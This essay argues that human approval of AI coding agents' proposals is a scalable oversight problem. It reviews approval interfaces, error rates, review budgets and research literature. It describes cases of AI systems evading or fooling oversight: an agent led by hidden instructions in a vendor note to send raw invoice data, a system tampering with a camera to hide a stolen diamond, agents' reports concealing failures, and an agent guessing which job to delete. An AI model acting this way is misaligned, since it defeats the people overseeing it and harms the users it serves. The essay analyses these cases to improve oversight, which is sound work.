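# Human approval of AI agents' proposals as a case of scalable oversight

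## What approving a proposal involves, and what scalable oversight is

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works on a task by taking actions, such as reading files, running commands, editing code and sending requests to other systems. Many agents stop before some of these actions and wait for a person to accept or reject a proposal, which may be a command, a plan, a draft or a code change. This person is called the approver. In a propose-then-approve design, the proposal takes effect only after someone accepts it.

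Scalable oversight is the AI safety research problem of how to supervise AI work well when direct human evaluation costs too much or is beyond the evaluator's ability. The term also covers the methods meant to solve it. The field developed around training models rather than approving agents' proposals, but someone with two minutes to approve a 400-line script faces a similar problem.

Most of the examples below come from coding agents, because their makers publish in some detail how approval works.

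### Permission prompts

A permission prompt is a request for the approver to allow one action. In an example from Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, the prompt shows a short description ("Run the test suite"), the exact command (`npm test`) and a question about whether to proceed. The approver can allow the command, allow it and not be asked again about commands of this form, allow it and switch to auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions in the person's place, or refuse.

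The approver sees the text of a command, but what the command does depends on things that aren't on the screen. `npm test` runs whatever the project's configuration file defines as its tests, and a person who hasn't opened that file lately is taking its contents on trust. It is also easy to miss how the agent arrived at the command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case, adapted from the company's incident log, in which a user asked an agent to cancel "my job", and the agent queried the computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Someone reading only that delete command would see a plausible job name and no sign that the agent had guessed.

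In Claude Code, answering "yes" to a proposal permits one action once, while "don't ask again" also permits later actions. For a shell command, "don't ask again" saves a rule that applies in later sessions anywhere in the same repository (the version-controlled folder that contains the project). For file edits, the approval lapses when the session ends. The rules match text, and an asterisk in a rule stands for any text. Anthropic warns about rules such as `devbox run *`, where devbox is a tool that runs other commands inside a development environment, because the rule also covers `devbox run rm -rf .`, an instruction to delete the current folder. Claude Code withholds the "don't ask again" options when the prompt can't display everything they would allow. This helps, but users still approve patterns without seeing every command that will match them.

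Approvers can attach a comment to their answer. If they refuse, the agent receives the comment as the reason, but if they approve, it receives the comment only after the action has run. Approvers therefore can't use a comment to set a condition such as "yes, but only on the test database".

In other designs, the agent asks for approval at a different point. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox that typically confines it to the current project folder and, by default, cuts off the network. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that a separate approval policy determines when the agent must stop and ask. Under the flow in OpenAI's *Auto-review*, it asks when it needs to cross the sandbox boundary. The prompt is therefore mainly about what the agent may access, and a bad edit to a file inside the folder may never come up for approval.

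### Plan approval

In plan approval, an agent asks a person to accept a list of intended steps before it carries out any of them. In Claude Code's plan mode, according to Anthropic's *permission modes* page, the agent reads files, runs commands to explore the project and writes a plan, normally without changing the source code. The approver can then accept the plan and let the agent continue in auto mode, accept it and review each edit, or ask for changes. They can also open the plan in a text editor and rewrite it.

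The approver reads a statement of what the agent intends to do. The code doesn't exist yet, and nothing guarantees that it will match the plan. Approval also covers more than the listed steps. It moves the session into a different mode and the agent starts editing, and under the first option no person reviews the individual edits before the agent makes them. The agent also makes every decision that the plan left open.

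Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they supervise coding agents. One used a travel example to describe the gap between a plan and the resulting code: if you tell the agent that you will go from X to Y with a stop at T, it writes that one stop into the code, when the right solution is a new parameter for how long to stop. Several others nonetheless treated the plan as a faithful proxy for what the agent would do, and checked it to avoid checking the code, which is usually much longer. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, so the interviews can't establish how common this habit is.

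### Diffs and pull requests

A diff shows a proposed code change line by line, with removed and added lines marked. A pull request is a request to merge such a change into a project. Of the three forms, this one gives the approver the most to read, but the work already exists when they read it.

A diff leaves out most of the unchanged code, and a fault often lies in how a changed line interacts with unchanged code elsewhere. A diff also doesn't show what the program does when it runs. Developers use tests to check that, and Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed some who treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. But a passing test shows only that the code does what the test checks, and the agent may have written the test too.

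Reading code that one did not write is also difficult. One developer in the study called their understanding of agent-written code "very surface level". Another had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month before, after reviewing every line and finding that the lines "looked legit". A third insisted on reading and approving every line because colleagues make decisions that depend on somebody knowing how the code works. A developer who asks for a correction has to read everything again, because the agent may change other parts of the code while making the fix.

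Approving a pull request permits the merge, and in some projects a merge automatically sends the new code to live systems. A diff may also show changes that have already been made, in which case it isn't a proposal to make them. For example, Claude Code has a mode in which the agent edits files without asking and the person reads the changes afterwards. By then the edits have taken effect on the local copy, and only the merge still needs approval.

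Of the three forms, only the permission prompt is becoming less common. Claude Code sessions in a terminal or in the VS Code editor now start in auto mode by default, so an automatic approver, a model that accepts or rejects proposals in the person's place, handles many requests that used to reach a human. People still decide on plans. By default, the automatic approver blocks the agent from merging a pull request that no human has approved, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production (live) systems themselves.

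### Misses and false alarms

An approver can err by accepting a bad proposal or rejecting a good one. Here, a proposal is bad if the approver would reject it on learning its full effects, and good otherwise. The miss rate is the share of bad proposals that the approver accepts, and the false alarm rate is the share of good proposals that the approver rejects. Anthropic calls these the false-negative rate and the false-positive rate when it measures its automatic approver.

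Suppose an agent submits 1,000 proposals, of which 10 are bad. An approver who accepts 4 of the bad ones and rejects 99 of the 990 good ones has a miss rate of 40% and a false alarm rate of 10%. Neither rate means much without the other, because an approver can bring the false alarm rate to zero by accepting everything, or the miss rate to zero by rejecting everything.

The overall approval rate is even less informative. In the same example, a person who clicks yes every time approves 100% of proposals and a person who never makes a mistake approves 99%, so their decision logs look nearly the same. Misses are also harder to count than false alarms, because people can complain when a wrongly rejected proposal stalls a task, but a wrongly accepted one looks like any other approval until someone notices the damage.

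### Two definitions of scalable oversight

The term "scalable oversight" goes back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which lists it among five practical research problems. The problem arises when a designer knows what good work is, or at least has a way to find out, but can't check often. In the paper's running example of an office-cleaning robot, the designer's real objective might be how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours. That takes too long to do for every training example, so the designer relies on signals that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor, and the robot can satisfy that test by hiding the mess.

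The remedy that Amodei and colleagues discuss at most length is making good use of limited careful evaluation, through what they call semi-supervised reinforcement learning. The agent sees its reward (the score it learns from) on only a small fraction of its attempts, perhaps 10% in the simplest experiment they suggest, and has to learn which easily obtained signals predict the reward, and when. This assumes that a trustworthy evaluation exists and that the only obstacle is the resources it takes.

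Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, drop that assumption. They describe the problem as supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task requires. The supervision has to stay reliable even when the model knows things its supervisors don't or is deliberately misleading them, and in those cases a few more hours of inspection may not help.

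The first definition concerns the cost of evaluation, and the second concerns the evaluator's ability. A rough test is whether the evaluator would get the answer right with unlimited time. If so, the obstacle is cost. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) makes much the same distinction. It classes mistakes from limited time, attention or care as tractable, and poor evaluation of difficult tasks as fundamental, on the grounds that people can give bad feedback even with perfect information and extended time. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) treats high cost and inherent complexity as two sources of one problem.

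In practice, the distinction between lacking skill and lacking time is not sharp, as an experiment by Bowman and colleagues illustrates. They wanted participants who could not reliably answer questions on their own, and they created that condition in two ways. Five participants faced specialised exam questions, for which they mostly lacked the knowledge. Another five had five minutes to answer questions about a story that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. The second group lacked time rather than skill, yet served equally well as a model of supervisors who cannot do a task reliably by themselves. When participants could question an unreliable chat assistant, they scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. These results are encouraging, though the sample was small.

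Much of this literature is about training. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) still describes the problem as providing accurate training supervision. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) comes closer to the approver's situation. It argues that even if we had methods that could settle whether a very capable system's action is acceptable, applying them to every action would take too many resources, more so in deployment than in training.

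Four of the methods that researchers have proposed are candidates for use in a review workflow:

- Decomposition splits a hard evaluation into smaller ones that a person or a weaker model can do.
- Critique adds a critic, a model that points out possible faults in a proposal and leaves the decision to the approver.
- Debate has two models argue opposite sides before a judge, a person or weaker model who gives the verdict.
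- Weak-to-strong training trains a stronger model on the imperfect labels of a weaker supervisor, in the hope that it does better than its labels.

### An example: deleting inactive accounts

Suppose an employee at an online service company asks an agent to delete customer accounts that have been inactive for two years. The agent submits three proposals, one after another.

The first is a plan to find the accounts with no login in the past two years, copy them to an archive, and then delete them and their linked records from the live database. The second is a script that does this, which the approver sees as a diff. The third is a one-line command that runs the script on the live database.

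The proposals contain two faults. Fault A is that the script judges whether a customer is "inactive" by the date of last login. Some paying customers use the service only through an automated interface, so their own software exchanges data with it every day but nobody logs in. The script wrongly treats these customers as having been inactive for years.

Fault B comes from how two steps combine. The archive step copies accounts but not their invoices, and the delete step removes both. Each step looks right alone, since an archive step should copy accounts and a deletion shouldn't leave behind invoices with no account. Together, they destroy billing records that were never archived.

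An approver can see Fault A in the plan, in the words "no login", but only if they know that such customers exist and think of them while reading. Fault B is barely visible in the plan, where "linked records" could mean many things. The approver can find it in the script by comparing the list of what the script copies with the list of what it deletes. The permission prompt for the command shows neither fault, only the script's name and the database it will run on. Approving the prompt starts the deletion.

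## The argument that approving proposals is a scalable oversight problem

The argument has four premises:

1. Approval protects against bad proposals only if the approver's verdict depends on whether the proposal is good.
2. The verdict can depend on this only if the approver can evaluate the proposal with the time and knowledge they have.
3. Agents increasingly submit proposals that approvers can't evaluate with that time and knowledge.
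4. Supervising work that one can't fully evaluate is what scalable oversight means.

Therefore, for a growing number of proposals, approval is subject to the scalable oversight problem, and it protects people only to the extent that someone solves that problem.

Whether agents' proposals exceed what approvers can reliably judge is an empirical question, and the answer depends on how often approvers miss bad proposals and why. The other premises can already be debated. The last one has practical consequences, although it looks like a question of terminology. If approval is a scalable oversight problem, methods such as critique and debate, which researchers developed mainly for training, become candidates for helping approvers.

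### What approval does when nobody evaluates

Suppose an approver accepts 90% of proposals at random. Out of 1,000 proposals, 10 of them bad, they will accept about 900, including 9 of the bad ones on average. Bad proposals therefore make up about 1% of what takes effect, the same share as in what the agent submitted. The approver stops about one bad proposal, but having the agent do 10% less work would reduce the damage by the same amount. The miss rate (the share of bad proposals accepted) is 90%, and the false alarm rate (the share of good proposals rejected) is 10%. The two rates add up to 100% on average whenever the verdict doesn't depend on the proposal's quality, and approval works as a filter only when the sum is lower.

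People disagree about which proposals are good, which makes error rates harder to measure. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), a study of software that decides which agent actions to send to a human, reports only moderate agreement between reviewers about how risky 125 actions were (Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). This disagreement doesn't refute the premise, as long as a "good" proposal means one that the particular approver would accept if they knew its full effects.

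A stronger objection is that approval has purposes other than protection. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the idea of a human in the loop to several traditions. In aviation, the human is there to prevent unintended harm. In the debate over autonomous weapons, the human authorises consequential actions, and in machine learning, human responses help to train the system. Someone could accept that approvers catch very few problems and still want approval for the sake of responsibility, consent or the chance to state a preference.

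Approval still largely establishes who is responsible, even when the approver evaluates the proposal poorly. If the employee in the account-deletion example approves the command, the log records who authorised it, whether or not they read the script. (Whether it is fair to blame someone for a fault they had no realistic chance of finding is a separate question.) Approvers can also still express preferences about things they can see. The employee may be the only person who knows whether two years is the right cutoff, and they can say so without reading any code.

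Consent is more fragile. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an external auditor only the summary totals. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient, the tool is permitted, and the file name is unremarkable. If the user clicks yes, they have consented on the record to the very transfer they had ruled out. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative authorization failure, because nobody can recognise it without relating the request to earlier steps.

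So the first premise holds for approval as a form of protection. Approval can still be worth having for other reasons where it no longer protects, but a company that cites its approval step as a reason to think its agents are safe is relying on it for protection.

### Is evaluating easier than producing?

A natural reply to the worry about capable agents is that checking work takes less skill than doing it. If so, approvers could judge proposals from agents whose work they couldn't do themselves.

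The classic statement of this is *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018). In reward modelling, a user gives feedback on an agent's behaviour, a second model learns to predict the user's judgement, and its predictions serve as the reward for training the agent. The method rests on the assumption that for many tasks, "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior". Evaluation can be easier in that it takes less labour or fewer insights.

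Leike and colleagues support the assumption with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems require. Given a map of cities and roads, finding a round trip that visits every city exactly once can take a very long time, but checking a proposed trip is quick. Problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly form the class NP, and problems that a computer can solve quickly form the class P. Most computer scientists believe that the two classes differ, which would mean that some solutions are much harder to find than to check. In logical notation, the agent has to show that ∃x φ(x) by finding a behaviour x that passes the user's evaluation φ, while the user only has to apply φ to the x that the agent found.

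How well this describes approval depends on the proposal. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* uses sudoku as an example of work that is slow to do and trivial to check. The checker confirms that the solver kept the printed digits and that every row, column and box contains each digit from 1 to 9. A sudoku solution is the ideal case because the rules are complete, everyone knows them in advance, and nothing outside the grid matters.

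A patch that comes with tests is in between. Running the tests takes little effort, but the approver has to judge whether they cover everything that matters. A test for the account-deletion script might create an account with a last login three years ago, run the script and confirm that the account is gone. The script would pass this test and still delete the paying customers who never log in. Someone has to think of those customers before they can write a test that exposes the fault. Wei's other example, that people can quickly verify whether a site like Instagram works, has the same limit. A visitor can see that the pages load but not whether the site leaks private messages.

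The claim that a program has no security hole is among the hardest to check. It has the form ∀y φ(x, y), meaning that program x behaves safely for every input y that an attacker might send. If a reviewer finds one dangerous input, a colleague can often confirm it in minutes. But if the reviewer searches for a week and finds none, that doesn't prove the program is safe. The analogy with NP doesn't apply here, because the agent has no short piece of evidence that would settle the matter.

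Critics of the assumption have used such cases to argue that writing something is sometimes easier than reviewing it. A programmer can keep to methods they understand, while a reviewer has to assess whatever they are given. For instance, anyone can write a program that obviously stops, but no procedure can decide for every possible program whether it will stop. Defenders reply that a reviewer judges one particular program and can send it back for a plainer version if it is too hard to follow. This reply applies well to approvers, since their job includes rejecting proposals, but many of the proposals they send back will have been fine, so the false alarm rate goes up.

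Another objection is that non-experts check a proposal only against the criteria they think of, and may miss the one it fails. The usual answer is that the same person would have made the same mistake when producing the work, so evaluating it is still no harder than producing it. I think this is only partly right, because people learn things while they work. An employee who wrote the deletion script by hand would probably look through some of the accounts it selected, and might notice that several belonged to paying customers.

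Jan Leike has since defended the principle in more general terms. In his essay *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, he calls it true of many domains, including AI alignment research. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk to other researchers, he grants that cryptography has exceptions, since encrypting a message is much easier than breaking the encryption. In his view, the important question is whether the principle fails for the tasks we care about.

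But a proposal can be easier to evaluate than to produce and still be too hard for an approver to evaluate in the time available. If a script takes a day to write and two hours to check, an approver with two minutes can't check it. Leike's example in the talk is a language model that writes an entire code base. He says that people would find this very hard to evaluate reliably, because they are not good at finding subtle bugs, but that they could much more easily confirm a bug that another model had pointed out. So even a leading defender of the principle doesn't expect it to be enough for an approver who works alone. The 2018 assumption is also about outcomes, but an approver has to decide before there is an outcome.

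Leike and colleagues mention another exception that applies directly to approval. Evaluating an answer is no easier than producing it when the answer is a bare yes or no, as with "Is this script safe to run?", because there is almost nothing to check. They add that the assumption holds again if the user asks for an explanation, since explanations are typically easier to evaluate than to produce. An explanation helps only if it is accurate, though, and Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents' reports concealed failures.

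The second premise needs one qualification, since a verdict can track quality without a complete evaluation. An employee who refuses to run any deletion without a full backup of the database doesn't have to find either fault in the script, because the backup would make most of the damage reversible. Simple rules like this give approval some value even when the approver doesn't understand the work, so protection depends only partly on evaluation.

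### Does the definition cover approval?

Read literally, the two standard definitions of scalable oversight don't cover every case of approval. The 2016 definition, as *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) summarises it, is about training AI models, and an approver usually isn't training anything. The 2022 definition doesn't mention training, but it assumes that the system may be more skilled than its supervisor. An expert developer with two minutes to approve a script therefore fits neither definition exactly, although they have little time for oversight, as in the first, and have to supervise an AI system in practice, as in the second.

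Google DeepMind's term, amplified oversight, fits better. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* sets the goal that a person's feedback on a single output should be as good as if they understood all of the AI system's reasons for producing it and could reflect without limit on the right decision. An approver lacks this understanding and this ability to reflect. Someone who understood all of the agent's reasons would know that it had guessed which computing job to delete. Someone who could reflect without limit would compare what the deletion script archives with what it deletes, and notice the missing invoices.

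But the standard depends on what the AI system knows. If neither the agent nor the approver knows that some paying customers never log in, understanding the agent's reasons won't reveal this, and reflection alone may not either. The paper classifies harm that an AI system causes unknowingly as a mistake. It treats mistakes as out of scope and recommends ordinary safety engineering for them, such as testing and staged deployment. An approver wants to catch these mistakes too, so their task is broader than amplified oversight in this respect.

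The paper also doesn't equate the two. It says that amplified oversight generally keeps humans involved in training, evaluation and monitoring, which covers deployed systems. But elsewhere it lists checking in with the user before important and irreversible actions as a behaviour that developers can train into a model. These ideas are compatible, because a check-in determines when the agent asks, and amplified oversight is meant to help the person answer well.

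*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) goes further and explicitly applies the term "scalable oversight" to agents that take one action after another, which it calls a relatively underexplored area. Its procedure penalises risky actions and adjusts the penalty in response to what happens, so that the rate of undesirable outcomes converges to a target α chosen by the user. With a strong enough penalty, the agent always falls back on a baseline action. This is scalable oversight of actions, but α differs from a miss rate. In the earlier example, the miss rate is 40%, but undesirable outcomes follow only 0.4% of proposals.

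### Other diagnoses

Several recent works accept that approvers can't keep up with agents but don't conclude that approval is a scalable oversight problem. In *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) include in their definition of agentic AI that human oversight happens much less often than the agent acts. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that approving every action becomes impossible as chains of actions grow longer and more complex. It recommends that humans make decisions at chosen points, depending on the risk and reversibility of the action, and lists AI-assisted oversight as one of the available methods.

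*Oversight Has a Capacity* treats approval as a problem of allocating a reviewer's limited attention. It compares a guard that sends the reviewer five actions a day with one that sends five hundred, and argues that the second isn't obviously safer, because routine requests use up attention that a dangerous one needs. This is close to the 2016 version of scalable oversight.

Hossain and colleagues treat approval as a problem of consent and interface design. In their experiment, participants approved 55.0% of unsafe requests with a conventional prompt and 32.5% when they also saw the exact details of the action, the user's original restriction and a log of earlier events. Some apparent failures to evaluate requests are therefore due to missing information, which a better interface can supply. Missing information doesn't explain all the unsafe approvals, though, because participants who saw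 the additional details still approved about a third of the unsafe requests.

The sharpest disagreement comes from Mitchell and colleagues, who argue that people become less able to evaluate agents' work as they rely on agents. Scalable oversight researchers tend to take the evaluator's ability as given and study how to extend it. Mitchell and colleagues consider better tools necessary but not sufficient, and many of their remedies are organisational, such as breaks, rotating reviewers and regular practice without AI. If Mitchell and colleagues are right, a method that helps an approver today could leave that person less able to judge proposals a year later. That is a reason to add to the scalable oversight account of approval rather than reject it.

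*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports no documented case of a frontier AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production, and its authors know of no literature on scaling human oversight to large volumes of AI output. Classifying approval as scalable oversight suggests methods worth trying, but it isn't evidence that they work for approving proposals.

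### If only some proposals are too hard

Agents also submit many proposals that an approver can evaluate in seconds, such as correcting a typo in a document. The argument doesn't apply to these, because approving them is ordinary checking. But approval doesn't necessarily work well just because most proposals are easy to evaluate.

Suppose an approver judges 950 of 1,000 proposals perfectly and accepts the other 50, which are too hard to evaluate, because they look fine. If 8 of the 10 bad proposals are among those 50, the approver misses 80% of the bad proposals despite being able to evaluate 95% of all proposals. The protection therefore depends on what share of the bad proposals are too hard to evaluate, and agents may well make more of their mistakes on long or unfamiliar work.

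Now suppose the approver can tell which 50 proposals they can't evaluate, and rejects them all. The miss rate falls to zero, and the false alarm rate is only about 4%, because the approver rejects 42 of the 990 good proposals. Instead of rejecting these 50, the approver could send them to an expert or use a scalable oversight method on them alone.

This works only if the approver recognises which proposals are hard, and the invoice request in Hossain and colleagues' example looked easy. Leike similarly says in his talk that it is hard to know which tasks people can reliably evaluate, and that an AI system might come to know this better than its supervisors do.

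## Three reasons an approver misses a bad proposal

An approver who accepts a script that deletes the wrong accounts may have skimmed it, may have lacked the time to check it, or may have been unable to see the problem however long they looked. The decision log shows the same "yes" in each case, but the remedies differ. Each cause has a test, which asks what would have revealed the fault:

- **Inattention:** the approver would have caught the fault by reading the proposal properly.
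- **Lack of time:** reading wouldn't have been enough, but a long investigation would have caught it. The approver might have opened other files, run the script on a copy of the data or asked a colleague.
- **Lack of understanding:** no affordable investigation would have caught it.

More care would fix inattention and more hours would fix lack of time, so both belong to the version of scalable oversight that concerns how much time and effort evaluation takes. Lack of understanding belongs to the version that concerns the evaluator's ability. The boundary between the two versions depends on how much time and effort is considered reasonable. A company might be willing to spend a day checking a script that deletes customer records, but not a day on every command an agent wants to run.

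A company can apply the first two tests to its own approvers. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the approver catches them. If an ordinary reading would reveal the error, missing it is good evidence of inattention. To find misses caused by lack of time, the company could give a reviewer a day to investigate each proposal in a random sample of those approved. Neither exercise reveals faults that nobody can find by investigating. Those faults come to light when they cause damage, if at all, so the approved proposals may still contain some even if both exercises find nothing.

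### Applying the tests to the deletion script

In the account-deletion example, Fault A is that the plan treats paying customers who never log in as inactive. An approver who knows such customers exist but misses the fault has been inattentive. An approver who doesn't know about them could reread the plan many times without noticing the fault. They could instead run the script's selection step on a copy of the database and check how many of the selected accounts paid an invoice last month. That might take an hour, so this approver misses the fault for lack of time.

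Fault B is that the script archives accounts without their invoices and then deletes both. If the diff is short and the list of what the script copies is just above the list of what it deletes, a careful reader would catch the mismatch. If the lists are in different files and the approver has two minutes, the cause of a miss is lack of time. If the approver sees only the permission prompt, they have to do a short investigation, opening the script to find either list.

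The cause of a miss therefore depends on the approver and what is on their screen, as well as on the fault. A poor display counts as lack of time under these tests, since the approver could have looked for the missing information. Neither fault has to be missed for lack of understanding, since a developer who knew the billing system would probably find both in an afternoon.

### A camera that shows the wrong thing

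Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe a case in which a proposal can be bad in ways that no investigation would reveal. An AI system controls a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. People can watch the room through a camera, but they don't know how to operate the machinery. One model predicts what the camera will show after a sequence of actions. People judge these predicted videos, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and the system searches for actions whose predicted video people would rate as good.

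Many of the action sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so they judge them by the predicted result. They can be fooled this way, because a sequence that swaps the diamond for a fake, or tampers with the camera, also leads to a video of a diamond on its pedestal. The people in this example are helping to train a system rather than approving each action, but an approver who can't follow a plan and judges it by what it is supposed to achieve is in much the same position.

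Which cause applies depends on how the tampering works. If it is crude, a more attentive viewer might notice something odd in the video. Christiano and colleagues also imagine a camera with a hundred software vulnerabilities a person could think of. A human operator builds an attack around number 9. An observer thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign that anyone used them, and concludes that the camera is fine. The observer missed the attack for lack of time, since checking all hundred would have exposed it.

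The hardest version is an example of lack of understanding. The AI system exploits a fact about transistors, the tiny switches in computer chips, to corrupt the camera's memory under conditions that look harmless. The attack relies on physical principles that no human understands, so the observer can check everything they know about and still see a diamond.

Even here, the observer only needs to know whether the diamond is still in the room. Christiano and colleagues argue that the prediction model must in some sense represent the tampering, or it couldn't predict what the camera will show afterwards. They propose training the model to answer questions about what is really happening. If it truthfully answered that the diamond was gone, people could reject the plan without understanding how the theft worked.

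Training the model to answer truthfully is difficult because people can supply correct answers only for situations they understand. In those situations, a truthful model gives the same answers as a model that reports what a person would conclude from the video. Their answers differ only when a person would be fooled, which is when the answer matters most. If people's answers contain mistakes, training even favours the model that imitates those mistakes. In its announcement of the report, the Alignment Research Center describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

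Christiano and colleagues deliberately consider the worst case and reject a training method once they can describe one plausible situation where it fails. Their argument shows that a model's answers might be untrustworthy, but not how likely this is.

Installing more cameras would be an easier remedy. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" supports using many independent sensors but argues against relying on them, since a sophisticated enough plan could fool those too. It also argues that it would be dangerous to need ever more sensors to protect the diamond from the system that guards it.

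For cruder faults, though, different evidence can help more than a better judge. *Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (2026) tested whether automated judges could detect tampering with a system from its outputs alone, when the tampering was designed to keep those outputs correct. The most capable judge, a GPT-5-generation model, accepted 94.1% of the tampered outputs, while a simple rule-based scorer accepted 88.6%. A separate check of the system's identity accepted none. The stronger judge did worse because it was better at recognising correct answers, and correctness had nothing to do with the fault. An approver who misses a fault may similarly understand the work well enough but be looking at the wrong evidence.

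Spinellis (2026), in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, argues that reviewers often can't tell when they don't understand a change, so they wouldn't know to pass it on. Programmers who change code by hand have to understand it, or they will probably fail. But a reviewer can accept an AI-generated change that has passed its automated tests without understanding it. Spinellis cites psychological research in which people overestimated how well they could explain devices such as can openers and sewing machines, and suggests that the same could apply to code. He offers no measurements of code review, so this is a plausible extension of the research rather than a finding. He advises reviewers to be even more vigilant. That may help with inattention, but it does little for a reviewer who wrongly believes they understand the code.

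### Is the problem mainly one of quantity?

Shlegeris (2024), in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, defines scalable oversight to cover actions that an AI has "taken or proposed", so it includes approval. He focuses on the case where AI systems take many actions, and people could eventually understand any one of them if they investigated for long enough, but don't have time to do that for each. He considers this case more central than the one that discussions often focus on, in which people couldn't understand the actions at all. When time is the constraint, the purpose of scalable oversight is to get better judgements for the same amount of human time, or equally good judgements for less.

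Shlegeris argues that an organisation has to oversee many actions, so it must decide how much human labour to spend on each, and that this budget determines how subtle a fault can be before people miss it. Nobody will spend a whole AI project's budget on checking one action. Some faults are so subtle that people would miss them even then, but Shlegeris expects the size of the budget to matter a great deal in practice, because he thinks much of the risk comes from early powerful systems that aren't much smarter than people. He finds it implausible that such a system could take a dangerous action that people would miss even if they spent the entire budget on checking it, but very plausible that they would miss it within an ordinary budget.

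The argument therefore depends on how capable the agents are. It fits the deletion script well, since a competent developer could find both faults, but it fits the transistor attack badly. Shlegeris doesn't deny that such cases exist, and the disagreement with work like *Eliciting latent knowledge* is largely about which cases to prepare for first.

If he is right, researchers should study situations in which they can evaluate a few actions themselves, but only slowly and at high cost. He also asks for research on how the quality of human oversight changes with the resources people put into it, for example when they search code for backdoors (hidden ways in that an attacker could use). He asks, too, whether training should use fewer judgements of higher quality. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024) later studied this trade-off. An approver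 has less freedom to make it than someone training a model, because every proposal needs a decision.

In the replies to *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, one reader asked what it would mean to understand an action. If an AI that solves mazes turns left, there seems to be nothing to understand about the turn apart from the plan for the whole maze. Another participant answered with an example close to approval, in which an agent adds a feature to a code base, runs tests in a sandbox and submits a pull request. The reviewer has to judge how good the change is and whether it does harm, such as by adding a vulnerability. To do so, they need to know parts of the code base, what the tests cover and what the change was for, and they may read the full record of the agent's actions.

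The reader then suggested describing the agent's work as a series of subproblems. The reply was that reviewers need to understand each subproblem well enough to judge the solution they were given, even if they don't know the best one. A further reply was that in the maze, reviewers can mostly judge where the AI ends up and how long it took, without looking at each turn.

The maze objection doesn't defeat Shlegeris's argument, but it does mean that oversight takes longer than it seems to, because evaluating a command includes working out what the command is part of. An approver who sees only the command that runs the deletion script is like someone who sees only a single left turn in the maze. They could wait and judge the result, as in the maze, but by then the script would have deleted the invoices.

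Shlegeris also separates two ways oversight can be too slow. Throughput is how many judgements of a given quality people can make within their budget, and latency is how long each judgement takes to arrive. An approver who does all their reviewing between four and six in the afternoon may get through every proposal, so throughput is fine, but an agent that submitted a proposal at nine in the morning waits at least seven hours. Hiring a second approver doubles throughput, but if a careful review takes 12 minutes, an agent still waits at least that long for one.

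### A review budget with numbers

Suppose agents submit 200 proposals a day and an approver has two hours to review them. That leaves 36 seconds per proposal. If a careful review takes 12 minutes, the approver can carefully review 10 proposals, or 5%.

Say 2 of each day's 200 proposals are bad. If the approver picks 10 at random to review carefully, each bad one has a 5% chance of being among them. On average, the approver carefully reviews 2 × 0.05 = 0.1 bad proposals a day, or one every ten days. If a model instead ranks the proposals by risk and places 80% of the bad ones in the top 10, an approver who carefully reviews those 10 sees an average of 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 bad proposals a day. To match that with random selection, the approver would have to review 160 proposals carefully each day, which would take 32 hours.

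By comparison, a tool that halved the time a careful review takes would let the approver review 20 proposals a day, but a random 20 would include only 0.2 bad ones on average. In this example, choosing the right proposals to review matters much more than reviewing faster.

The approver could also skim every proposal for 36 seconds. If skimming catches a share *s* of the bad proposals, the approver catches 2*s* of them a day. Even if a careful review never fails, skimming everything catches more than carefully reviewing 10 random proposals if *s* is above 5%. It catches more than using the ranking only if *s* is above 80%. So an approver without a useful ranking is probably better off skimming everything, and one with a good ranking should concentrate on the top of the list.

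The 80% is an assumption, and a ranking model may overlook the most harmful proposals. Even with this ranking, if the approver accepts the other 190 proposals unread, 0.4 bad ones a day still take effect, or two in a five-day week. Careful reviews also miss some bad proposals, and if they catch only half of those they cover, the approver stops 0.8 a day rather than 1.6. They catch none of the faults that the approver can't understand, even if the ranking puts those proposals first.

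### Review load at one company

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a software company asked engineers to use AI to double their number of merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to review there, using 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

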